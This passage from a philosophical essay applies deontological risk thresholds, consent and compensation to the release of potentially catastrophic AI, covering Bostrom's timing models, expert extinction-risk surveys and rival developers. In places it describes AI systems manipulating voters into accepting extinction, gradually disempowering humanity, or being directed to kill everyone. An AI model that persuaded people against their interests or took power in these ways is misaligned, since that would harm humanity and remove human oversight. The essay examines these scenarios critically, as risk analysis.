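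Smith answers that the gamble and the crossing are not equivalent, because death is one of the normal results of the gamble, whereas being hit by a car while crossing the street would need a special explanation. If he is right, people can drive to collect $10 without admitting that enough money would justify killing someone. But if probability is all that matters, the absolutist's ordinary behaviour suggests that she already weighs lives against small benefits.

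## Consent, compensation and expected benefit

Someone who crosses a street to pick up a $10 note chooses to risk her own life, but a developer who releases a dangerous AI system risks the lives of people who have not chosen to take that risk. He might argue that they would agree to it, that he can pay them for it, or that it is good for them on balance.

### Actual, hypothetical and political consent

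Actual consent is agreement a person really gives. If she gives it freely and knows what she is agreeing to, she waives her right, as the boxer does, and the act no longer infringes it. When a patient accepts an operation with a 5% chance of killing her, the surgeon does not violate her right to life even if she dies. In Catholic moral theology, a victim's agreement cannot make an intentional killing permissible, but patients may still accept dangerous surgery.

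A developer whose system might kill everyone would need this agreement from eight billion people, including infants, who cannot give it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to lift. He asks his three passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers say no. Häggström points out that, unlike the driver, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking by releasing GPT-5.

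Hypothetical consent is the consent someone would give if asked. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient, which is reasonable if they know something about her values. If she is awake, they have to ask her, and they can't operate if she refuses, even if most people would have said yes. Most adults can answer a question about AI, so a developer who relies on hypothetical consent has to explain why he hasn't asked them.

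Political consent is a decision by a vote, or by an elected government, that binds those who opposed it. Häggström turns to it because individual consent seems unworkable for large projects, since hardly any could go ahead if everyone had a veto. But anything less than a veto, in the words he quotes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". He therefore asks for democratic consent, after election campaigns in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for at least the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

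### Whether a majority can waive a dissenter's right

Suppose the surgeon in Transplant lets her six patients vote on whether to cut up the healthy one. The proposal passes by five votes to one, but killing him is no more acceptable than before. If the right to life belongs to him, only he can waive it. Nozick makes a similar point with a story about a slave whose master gradually hands control to ten thousand other people. They vote on what the slave must do, and eventually let him vote too. Nozick asks at what stage he stopped being a slave.

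Governments expose dissenters to risks, for example by building roads, and the threshold rule can explain why this is permissible. Below the threshold, a large enough benefit can justify a risk without anyone's consent, and a vote is a fair way to decide whether the benefit is large enough. Above it, the government would need a waiver from each person at risk, which a vote cannot provide. Hansson's dilemma is therefore less serious for absolutists who accept a threshold, because they give people a veto only over risks above it.

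Consent can still make some dangerous projects permissible. A drug trial that endangers only volunteers may be very risky without infringing anyone's right to life. But a risk of extinction cannot be limited to volunteers. If 99% of humanity agreed to a launch with a 5% chance of killing everyone, the other 80 million people would each face that risk without having agreed to it.

Public agreement may still be necessary, even if it is not enough. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely. The institute also polled 2,000 American adults. About 64% said that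 superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The poll covered only one country, and the institute, which has a position on the question, did not ask what probability of death people would accept. But the results make it hard for a developer to claim that the public has already agreed.

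A vote would also mean less if AI systems had campaigned in it. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, considers a highly persuasive system that convinces people to let humanity die out. He thinks this could be a tragedy even if people chose it voluntarily, much as a suicide under social pressure can be. The system might not need to lie or threaten anyone, and D'Alessandro doubts there is a clear line between very skilful persuasion and manipulation. Successionists who hope for a peaceful handover by agreement would therefore need to show that people could have refused.

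### Why a strict consent requirement would rule out having children

Anyone who demands consent for every serious risk faces an objection from an unexpected direction. D'Alessandro reconstructs an argument that several philosophers, including Seana Shiffrin, have defended:

1. It is wrong to impose serious harm on someone without her consent.
2. Having a child imposes serious harms on the child, since every life contains some.
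3. Nobody can consent to being born.
4. Therefore it is wrong to have children.

Remaining childless wrongs nobody, because people who never exist have no rights. D'Alessandro worries that an AI system designed to follow such principles might come to favour human extinction. The argument is also a problem for opponents of AI, because if a developer may not endanger people without asking them, it is unclear why parents may create someone who will certainly suffer and die.

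One reply is that parents cannot ask for a child's consent before the child exists, and the child would not otherwise have had a safer life. A developer, by contrast, endangers people who already exist and have something to lose. This difference seems important, but it does not fully answer the argument. It would surely be wrong to create a child who would have a short life of constant agony, even though the child could not have refused beforehand.

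The first premise is probably too strong. Parents can usually expect their children to be glad to be alive, and they have no way to do better than that estimate. When people exist and can answer, an estimate is a poor substitute for asking them. A more careful premise would require consent for serious risks to people who are able to give or refuse it, and would protect infants and future children in some other way. This would allow most people to have children without letting a developer use the same justification.

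Shiffrin thinks that harming someone without consent is much easier to justify when it saves her from a worse harm than when it gives her a pure benefit. A rescuer may break an unconscious woman's arm to save her life. But in one of Shiffrin's examples, a rich man who cannot communicate with the people on a neighbouring island drops gold on them from a plane, and a piece breaks someone's arm. Even if the gold is worth more to the injured person than an unbroken arm, the donor seems accountable for the injury. Medicine from an advanced AI would rescue a dying patient, but an extra thousand years of life for a healthy twenty-year-old may be closer to a pure benefit, like the gold.

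### Paying people for the risk

Nozick considered three ways to handle a risky act. We could ban it, permit it but make the agent compensate anyone he harms, or permit it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk, whether or not he harms them.

He also asked why people shouldn't be allowed to infringe any right as long as they pay full compensation. One of his answers is that full compensation leaves the victim no better off, while the infringer keeps all the gains. If the infringer had needed the victim's agreement, the victim could have asked for a share. Another answer is that if anyone could break your arm as long as they compensated you, you would have reason to be afraid even if nobody ever did it, and nobody would owe you anything for that fear.

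Compensating only the people who are harmed does nothing for those who die, though their families may receive something. If everyone dies, there is no family to receive the money, no company to pay it and no court to order it. The prospect of liability therefore does little to deter a developer from risking extinction, even if an accident that killed a thousand people would bankrupt it.

Paying people in advance avoids this problem but creates two others. The first is that small payments for small risks may be impossible to manage. Suppose people would accept $100 for a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. At that rate, a man who imposes a one-in-a-billion chance on his neighbour by making toast owes the neighbour one cent. If even this slight risk infringes a right, as it does on views like McCarthy's, nearly everyone would owe such payments to many people every day. Calculating and delivering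 the payments would cost far more than the payments themselves. If nobody could act before paying, the paralysis problem would return.

The second is that the payments for large risks would be enormous. At the same rate, a 1% chance of death would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion for eight billion people. That is several times the world's annual output, and it is probably too low, since people tend to want proportionally more to accept a large risk than a tiny one. Even a developer who could afford to pay would need people to agree to take the risk in exchange for the money.

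Nozick also thought that if a society bans an activity because it might harm others, the people the ban protects owe compensation to those it seriously disadvantages. His example is a person with epilepsy whom the law forbids to drive. By analogy, people who want to delay advanced AI for their own safety might owe compensation to patients who hoped for its cures. Generous funding for other medical research would be a natural way to pay it.

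### Comparing 40 years of life with 1,400

A developer might say that the benefits of AI are the compensation. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the best-known case that people now alive have more to gain from AI than to lose. Much of his earlier work concerned the loss to future generations if humanity died out, but this paper counts only the interests of existing people. It sets aside artificial minds, and so excludes the benefits that successionists emphasise.

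Some critics compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. She may die during the operation, but the disease will kill her if she doesn't have it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

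His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Suppose that people can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 years after a successful launch. Launching increases their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.971,

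or about 97%.

Bostrom gets the rough figure of 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73. The figure of 1,400 years is roughly 1 divided by 0.0007, which is life expectancy if everyone's annual chance of death stayed at about 0.07%, as it is for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. The exact figures matter little, since even 1,000 years would give a break-even risk of 96%.

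Other assumptions matter much more. If later life is better or worse than present life, each number of years has to be multiplied by its quality. Bostrom also considers people who care less about years further in the future, and people for whom each extra year adds less value than the one before. Applied to the choice between launching now and never, his assumptions give these results:

| Assumption | Break-even risk |
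|---|---|
| 1,400 years after a successful launch | 97% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good as present life | 99% |
| 1,400 years, with extra years worth gradually less | 93% |
| 1,400 years, with future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 60 years, twice as good as present life | 67% |
| 60 years | 33% |

The 97% figure thus depends heavily on an enormous extension of life, and on people caring about its distant years as much as about next year. But even 33% is hundreds of times higher than the 0.1% limit an absolutist might set.

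Bostrom uses his model only to work out when a launch would raise life expectancy. He does not conclude that anyone should launch a system with a 97% chance of killing everyone, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the working paper he calls it "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise individual life expectancy, but in the version on LessWrong, an online forum, he calls this only "plausible".

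### Waiting for a safer launch

In practice, developers can wait while safety research reduces the danger. In Bostrom's next model, the average person has a chance of about 2.5% a year of dying while she waits, and the risk from a launch falls by a fixed percentage each year. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before a launch, m₁ the much lower rate after a successful one, and r the continuous rate at which the risk falls. His formulas imply that further delay stops raising life expectancy once the risk has fallen to

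(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, this gives:

| Annual reduction in the risk | Risk at which further delay stops paying |
|---|---|
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 1% |

These figures do not depend on the initial risk. If the risk is 19% and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, waiting another year makes the launch safer by about two percentage points. At that point, the average person's chance of dying before the launch cancels out the gain.

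Bostrom's later models assume that safety research would speed up once researchers had the finished system to study. In many of these models, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He also lists ways a pause could go badly, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

In an earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder concluded that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Binder found it worrying that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept an even higher risk. If future generations count, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of the people alive at the time, so it makes sense to wait longer before deploying AGI.

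### What the calculation leaves out

Häggström objects that Bostrom counts how long and how well people live but gives little weight to what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. A defender of Bostrom could reply that people are confused about their real interests, but Häggström considers this paternalistic. He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

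Jan Kulveit makes a similar point in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, noting that a real hospital patient decides whether to have the operation, while in Bostrom's analogy a social planner decides for everyone. This seems to be the most important weakness in the analogy, since surgery is permissible largely because the patient has agreed to it. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would wrong her even if the operation doubled her life expectancy.

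Many existing people also want their children to have happy lives and humanity to survive. Bostrom replies in the same discussion that he does not endorse a view that counts only existing people's interests, but sees that view as one component of a more plausible position. He adds that governments generally do much more for current citizens than for distant generations. That may be true, but people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any.

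Another participant tested how much this matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best delay for purely self-interested people in Bostrom's simple timing model is about nine years, when the risk is about 32%. People who would accept the 10% loss could wait about 22 years, until the risk was about 16%. A modest concern for posterity therefore more than doubles the delay, but the launch would still be very dangerous.

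Other critics say the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. An AI that served a few powerful people might leave everyone else in inescapable servitude, which could be worse than death. Medical research might also extend life substantially without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such progress would favour a longer wait. He estimates that if we expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would harm existing people no more than a delay of less than ten years would now.

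Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows x to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose someone could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. In the simple model, this is about as good as an immediate launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. It is obviously monstrous, and the critic thinks the launch is worse, because the massacre would leave survivors who could have children. Anyone who replies that hunting people down differs morally from allowing technological progress to continue concedes that life expectancy alone does not determine what is permissible. A developer who launches a system also does more than allow progress to continue.

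### When someone refuses a favourable gamble

The gamble is also better for some people than for others. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and ten more years of safety research would reduce this to 5%. Using Bostrom's 1,400 years, and keeping each person's annual chance of death constant until the launch, the expected remaining years of life are:

| Annual chance of death before the launch | Launch today | Launch in ten years |
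|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000, as for a healthy young adult | 1,120 | 1,333 |
| 1 in 40, Bostrom's average | 1,120 | 1,045 |
| 1 in 10, as for a frail old person | 1,120 | 496 |

The young adult does better by waiting, but the old person does much better if the launch happens today. Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as he says many theories of social welfare do, the best date is earlier still. He mentions that old people may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but expects young people's concern for their parents and grandparents to roughly balance this.

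It is risky to infer from people's circumstances what gambles they would accept. To show that very old people still value their lives, Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for these patients underestimated their reluctance to give up time.

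Even people who welcome advanced AI disagree about how much risk to accept for it. Häggström reports that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, would tolerate a 2% chance that AI development leads to extinction. Someone who accepts a 2% risk for a single system has not agreed to the same risk every time a company releases a new one. After 35 releases, each with an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction would exceed 50%.

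Suppose the old patient accepts a launch and the young adult refuses. With surgery, each could choose separately, but a launch affects everyone, so one of them must lose. An absolutist who sets the limit at 0.1% will say that the refusal is decisive when the risk is 20%. The patient's need gives her a strong reason to want the launch but no authority over the young adult's life, just as the five patients in Transplant have no claim to the sixth patient's organs. The refusal would be decisive even if the gamble were a good one for the young adult. People may turn down treatments that would benefit them, and a right that protected only sensible choices would be of little use to anyone who disagreed with the experts.

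Below the limit, as with the building of roads, one person's refusal need not stop a launch that would save millions of lives.

### Deaths that delay would allow

Bostrom replies to people who say that superintelligence would kill us all that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is nearly 0.8% of eight billion. If a launch would end all these deaths at once, a year's delay would save more existing people in expectation than it would let die only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. This assumption favors the case for speed, since even a very capable system would need time to develop and distribute cures.

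An absolutist can accept the arithmetic and still treat deaths from delay differently from deaths caused by a release. A developer who waits does not kill the person who dies of heart disease during the delay, but if he releases a dangerous system and it kills someone, she dies as a result of what he did. If these deaths had the same moral weight, the surgeon in Transplant would be permitted to kill one patient to save five. Deaths from delay still count as reasons to release a system when the risk is below the limit, but no number of them can justify a release when the risk is above it.

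The distinction is harder to apply when a government imposes the delay. A company that holds back its own system only fails to help, but a state that bans other people's systems uses force to keep help from reaching patients, which seems closer to stopping a rescue than to not attempting one. Whether the state wrongs the patients seems to depend on what the rescue would involve. If the police stop Foot's driver before she runs over the person on the path, they do not kill the five people she was hurrying to save, because she had no right to save them in that way. By the same reasoning, a ban on systems whose risk is above the limit wrongs nobody. A ban on a much safer system that would save many lives would be far harder to defend.

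Another challenge comes from acts that lower a person's overall chance of death. D'Alessandro thinks Charlotte Unruh correctly answers MacAskill and Mogensen's paralysis argument. She holds that the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it when an act does not increase anyone's risk, as judged beforehand. If a launch reduced the risk of death for every living person, an absolutist who accepted Unruh's view would have trouble condemning the launch merely because the developer would cause some of the remaining deaths.

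Bostrom's figures do not show that a launch would meet this condition, because average life expectancy can rise even if some people become more likely to die soon. A frail old person with a 10% annual chance of death has about a 65% chance of dying within ten years. A launch with a 5% chance of killing everyone could greatly reduce her risk over that period. A healthy young adult has only about a 0.5% chance of dying in that time, and the launch would raise it to at least 5%. He would be exposed to a much higher risk of dying soon in exchange for a longer life expectancy. Unless he has agreed to that trade, the developer cannot defend the launch by saying that no one's risk has gone up.

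## Five AI transition policies judged by these rules

The five transition policies below are invented, and their numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Each concerns a world of eight billion people.

- Policy A: a government directs AI systems to kill every human being, so that artificial minds can have the land and energy. The plan will almost certainly work.
- Policy B: a developer releases a system that has a 5% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise kill no one.
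- Policy C: a developer releases a system that exposes each person, independently, to a 1-in-100,000 chance of death.
- Policy D: a developer releases a hundred systems one after another, each with an independent 0.1% chance of killing everyone.
- Policy E: over several decades, AI systems take over most paid work and most public decisions. People gradually lose their income and political power, but nobody intends anyone to die.

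| Policy | Risk to each person | Chance that someone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 8 billion |
| B | 5% | 5% | 400 million |
| C | 0.001% | Practically 100% | 80,000 |
| D | 9.5% | 9.5% | 762 million |
| E | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The next table applies each rule to the constraint against killing. "Forbidden" means that no benefit could justify the policy, and "open" means that a large enough benefit could. The 1% threshold has three rows because an absolutist could apply it to each release, to the risk the whole policy imposes on each person, or to the chance that the whole policy kills anyone. The last row assumes that killing one person counts as much as saving 100, and gives the number of lives each policy must save to break even.

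| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Certainty rule | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| 1% limit per act | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Open | Unclear |
| 1% limit per person | Forbidden | Forbidden | Open | Forbidden | Unclear |
| 1% limit in total | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear |
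| Double effect | Forbidden | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Finite weights | Open above 800 billion lives | Open above 40 billion | Open above 8 million | Open above 76 billion | Unclear |

### Where the rules disagree

The certainty rule does not absolutely forbid even policy A, because the weapons might fail. It does not absolutely forbid C either, because the chance that C kills nobody is above zero, though it is a decimal with more than 34,000 zeros after the point. Zero tolerance forbids all five policies, including E, because several decades of upheaval carry some chance of killing someone.

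All three versions of the 1% limit forbid B, because it kills either everyone or no one. Double effect can permit B, since the developer intends no deaths and needs only a proportionate reason. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's figures for life extension will think the developer has such a reason.

Finite weights are stricter about B than one might expect. Let W be the number of lives saved that would balance one killing, and let p be the chance that a release kills everyone. A successful release can save at most the eight billion people now alive, so its benefit exceeds its cost only if

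(1 − p) × 8 billion > p × W × 8 billion,

which means

p < 1/(1 + W).

The limit is about 0.99% when W is 100 and about 0.1% when W is 1,000. A moderate deontologist who counts only existing lives therefore reaches a limit on extinction risk much like the absolutist's, and she can explain where it comes from. She would have no limit if each happy artificial mind counted as a life saved, so her dispute with successionists about B is mostly about whether creating someone is as good as saving someone.

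Policy C is permissible only if the 1% limit applies to each person, and D only if the limit applies to each release. The per-release version gives the worse result because it forbids C, which would kill about 80,000 people, but not D, which has an expected toll about 9,500 times as high.

C is a familiar kind of risk, which is a reason not to forbid both. Almost anything that billions of people use will kill some of them, and a strict limit on the chance of any death would rule out electricity. An annual risk of 1 in 100,000 would fall between the levels that HSE calls unacceptable and broadly acceptable. C is still not permissible without a very good reason for 80,000 deaths. With W at 100, the system would have to save eight million lives, which it could do by preventing about 13% of the world's deaths for one year.

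Lee-Stronach describes a case like D, in which a society runs a small risk every week of condemning a child to torture. In D, the eleventh release raises the total risk above 1%.

Finite weights also count against D, but for a different reason. Each release has an expected toll of eight million deaths, so it has to save 800 million lives. At most ten of the hundred releases could do that before there was nobody left to save. A regulator who credited every release with the same cures could approve all hundred without noticing that she had counted the same patients many times.

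### Losing income and power without dying

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and several co-authors, describes how something like E could happen. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI systems took over these roles, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people want, and people's loss of influence could become permanent without anyone planning it. David Krueger, a co-author, similarly says in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that "we are handing over more and more power" to AI as it automates the economy.

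Causing someone to lose their income does not usually infringe their rights. A weaver whose customers switch to machine-made cloth may be ruined, but they never owed him their business. The same seems to be true on Nozick's view if AI systems outcompete every worker in the world, provided nobody steals or uses force.

Nozick added the qualification that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes for the water, even if he acquired it fairly and everyone else's later dried up. If a few companies owned nearly all the land and energy, and a day of human labour was worth less than a day's food, the companies' property rights would presumably be limited in the same way. If they kept people off the land and let them starve, they would be infringing those people's rights, and some of the deaths could fairly be called killings.

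Officials who cancelled elections would infringe people's right to vote. In E, people might keep the vote while their representatives depended on AI systems that no representative understood or could overrule. Whether this infringes a right depends on whether people are entitled only to cast a ballot or also to have ballots affect what the government does. They seem to be entitled to both, because a vote that changes nothing is hardly worth having. But nobody is entitled to a fixed amount of influence, and every new voter slightly reduces everyone else's.

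People can agree to each step towards E, for example by buying a cheaper service or voting for a party that automates the tax office, without agreeing to where the steps lead, especially if nobody could see that beforehand. A defender of E therefore can't show that people consented to it just by pointing out that they chose each step. People also can't waive their children's rights. Every generation makes decisions that bind the next, such as borrowing money, but later voters can usually reverse them. They could not reverse E if their parents had given away the power to do so.

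If the right to a say in government is absolute, all three versions of the 1% limit forbid E, since the policy will almost certainly infringe that right even if it kills nobody. Double effect does not help planners who aim to transfer power. However, few absolutists would say that suspending an election can never be justified. Most will probably weigh E's harms against its benefits, except where people lose their lives or means of survival.

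### Estimates of the risk of extinction

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies.

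In one question, AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". (The English wording is from the same question in the 2023 survey, as quoted in Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.) The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023. AI Impacts also asked two variants of the question. Of the 1,489 researchers who answered across all three versions, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

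The spread is more informative than the average. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces results from what appears to be the same survey. A quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, and another quarter answered 25% or more. In 2023 the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Hanania comments that people can usually trust experts when they agree, but that experts in this field cannot agree on anything.

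The sample also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts drew on. The answers depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked for the year in which there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about the automation of every occupation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

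Some people who work on AI safety give higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts it at about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak publicly, so their views may not be typical even of their colleagues. By November some warnings were more urgent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking in a personal capacity, who saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster killing very many people within six months. The same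 article calls a timetable of months an outlier and says that many premises behind such warnings are hotly contested.

AI systems do not provide an independent opinion. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written.

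Forecasts give smaller disasters higher probabilities, but they often combine deaths with financial losses. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert in a panel surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. They thought that 18 of these each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, if developers and governments carried on as usual. An absolutist cannot use these figures directly, because a $100 billion loss would count even if nobody was killed.

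The AI Impacts question has a similar problem because it combines the outcome that B risks with something like the outcome of E. A researcher who answered 10% might think death accounts for most of that 10% or very little of it. In the same survey, 69% to 72% of researchers thought growing inequality and authoritarian control of populations each deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI systems with badly chosen goals.

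The survey question also covers all future AI, not a particular release. Policy D has a 9.5% chance of killing everyone, close to the median researcher's estimate of 10%, but none of its releases has more than a 0.1% chance. An absolutist who limits the risk of each act therefore cannot tell from the survey whether anyone has exceeded the limit yet.

Forecasts may also be optimistic partly because forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict the technology, as a reader commenting on Hanania's article suggests. If so, it would be a mistake to cite those forecasts as a reason for having no restrictions.

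### When nobody agrees on the probability

Developers could help by giving a numerical estimate of the risk of each release. In 2026, their system cards, which describe a new model's tests and dangers, rate risk in words such as "low". Nobody can compare "low" with a limit of 1%. Two engineers could agree that a risk is "low" when one means a chance of one in a million and the other means one in fifty. HSE attaches a figure to the phrase "broadly acceptable", so an inspector can dispute an operator's claim.

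In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) argues that no data support the numbers and that they lend authority to an otherwise wild claim. Much of this is fair, since no one has a record of past extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. But the threshold rule requires only a probability based on the agent's evidence, and that probability can be rough. The lack of data also doesn't show that the risk is below 1%.

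Suppose the evidence about a release supports risk estimates from 0.1% to 20%. If an absolutist forbids the release whenever any reasonable estimate is above 1%, her policy comes close to zero tolerance, because a single respectable pessimist could stop almost any new technology. If she instead permits it whenever any reasonable estimate is below 1%, a single optimist is enough to approve it, and her policy would have little more effect than the certainty rule.

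She could instead average the estimates according to how credible she finds them. If she is 90% confident in the optimists' 0.1% and gives the pessimists' 20% the remaining 10%, her estimate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%,

which is more than twice the limit. To get below 1%, she would have to be at least 95.5% confident that the optimists were right. A developer who thinks the pessimists are very probably wrong may therefore still be forbidden to go ahead.

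It is reasonable to ask developers to prove that the risk is below the limit, because they are about to expose other people to danger. The prosecution bears the burden of proof in a criminal trial for a similar reason: the state is about to punish the defendant, which would wrong him if he were innocent. The drawback is that some harmless systems will stay unreleased because nobody can prove they are harmless.

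The developer usually has the best evidence as well. In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR reported that development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so hardly anyone outside the company could check the conclusion. A company may have good commercial reasons for this, but it can't expect the people it endangers to accept its own estimate of the danger.

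Lee-Stronach distinguishes a decision rule, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which gives usable instructions for finding them. An absolutist could say that the 1% limit is only a decision rule, and that a release can exceed it even if nobody can tell. This position is coherent, but a developer deciding whether to release a system needs a procedure. That procedure would probably consist of required tests and outside inspections, and its designers would have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough.

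### Rival developers who each stay under the limit

Now suppose that the hundred releases in policy D come from ten rival developers, each of whom makes ten. The chance that one developer's releases kill everyone is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.00996,

or just under 1%. Every developer complies with the limit, even on Hawley's view that it covers an agent's whole course of action. Everyone alive still faces a risk of 9.5%.

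When a single developer made all the releases, each person could object to that developer about the whole 9.5% risk. Now that ten developers make them, each person can object to each developer about a risk of slightly less than 1%, and no developer has exceeded the limit. The people at risk are no better off, so it would be strange if their objection had disappeared.

An absolutist could require each developer to count its rivals' releases along with its own. The eleventh release would then be absolutely forbidden, whoever made it. But this rule would reward haste, because the first developers to release systems would use up the allowance, and a later developer with a safer system could not release it.

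It would be fairer to divide the allowance. To keep the total risk from a hundred releases below 1%, each release could carry a risk of no more than about 0.01%, a tenth of what D assumes. No developer can work out its share alone, since the share depends on how many releases there will be, and a developer who keeps to its share can't be sure that the others will keep to theirs. Governments face the same problem with fishing, where catches that are harmless individually can be ruinous in total, and they often set quotas. A government could set quotas for AI risk without assuming a general duty to rescue people, since even Nozick's minimal state exists to protect its citizens from force by others.

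The 9.5% figure also assumes that the risks are independent, which may be wrong. Kauk suggests that newer models may give similar answers because they share training data or alignment methods. Shared methods could also lead developers to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where all hundred systems are dangerous or none is, the total risk is only 0.1%, and the first harmless release shows that the rest are harmless too. Competition could instead raise the total risk if developers cut testing short to avoid falling behind. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* placed competitive dynamics among the five most likely sources of severe harm over the next five years.

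### "Others will build it anyway"

A developer under pressure from rivals may argue that waiting would not make anyone safer. Suppose his system has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and if he waits, a less careful rival will release one with a 5% chance. People will face a risk of wrongful death whatever he does. He compares himself to the lorry driver whose brakes have failed, and says he should choose the smaller risk.

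But the lorry driver will probably hit someone whichever way she steers, whereas the developer can leave his system switched off. If the rival's system then kills people, the rival will have killed them. The developer therefore has an option that does not break the constraint against killing, even though it leaves people in danger.

Lee-Stronach's condition about forced choices supports the same conclusion. He compares it to a requirement of necessity, which forbids wrongs we could avoid. The condition would favour the 2% release over a 5% release by the same developer, but holding back is less wrongful than either. The lorry comparison better fits a developer who has already released a dangerous system. If hospitals depend on the system, both shutting it down and leaving it running might kill people, and the developer should do whichever is less likely to.

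Still, forbidding a release that would reduce everyone's risk from 5% to 2% seems harsh. Suppose a gunman is about to fire at a sleeping man with a revolver that has a 5% chance of going off. He will leave if you instead fire at the man with a revolver that has a 2% chance. Many people would think that you may, and that the sleeper would thank you. Charlotte Unruh's view supports them, because your shot raises nobody's risk. An absolutist could accept this by limiting how much an act raises a person's risk above what he would otherwise face.

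The defence then depends on whether the release really stops the rival. If both systems come out, the risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or 6.9%, which is worse than if the developer had waited. Let q be the probability that his release stops the rival's. Releasing reduces the risk only if

0.02q + 0.069(1 − q) < 0.05,

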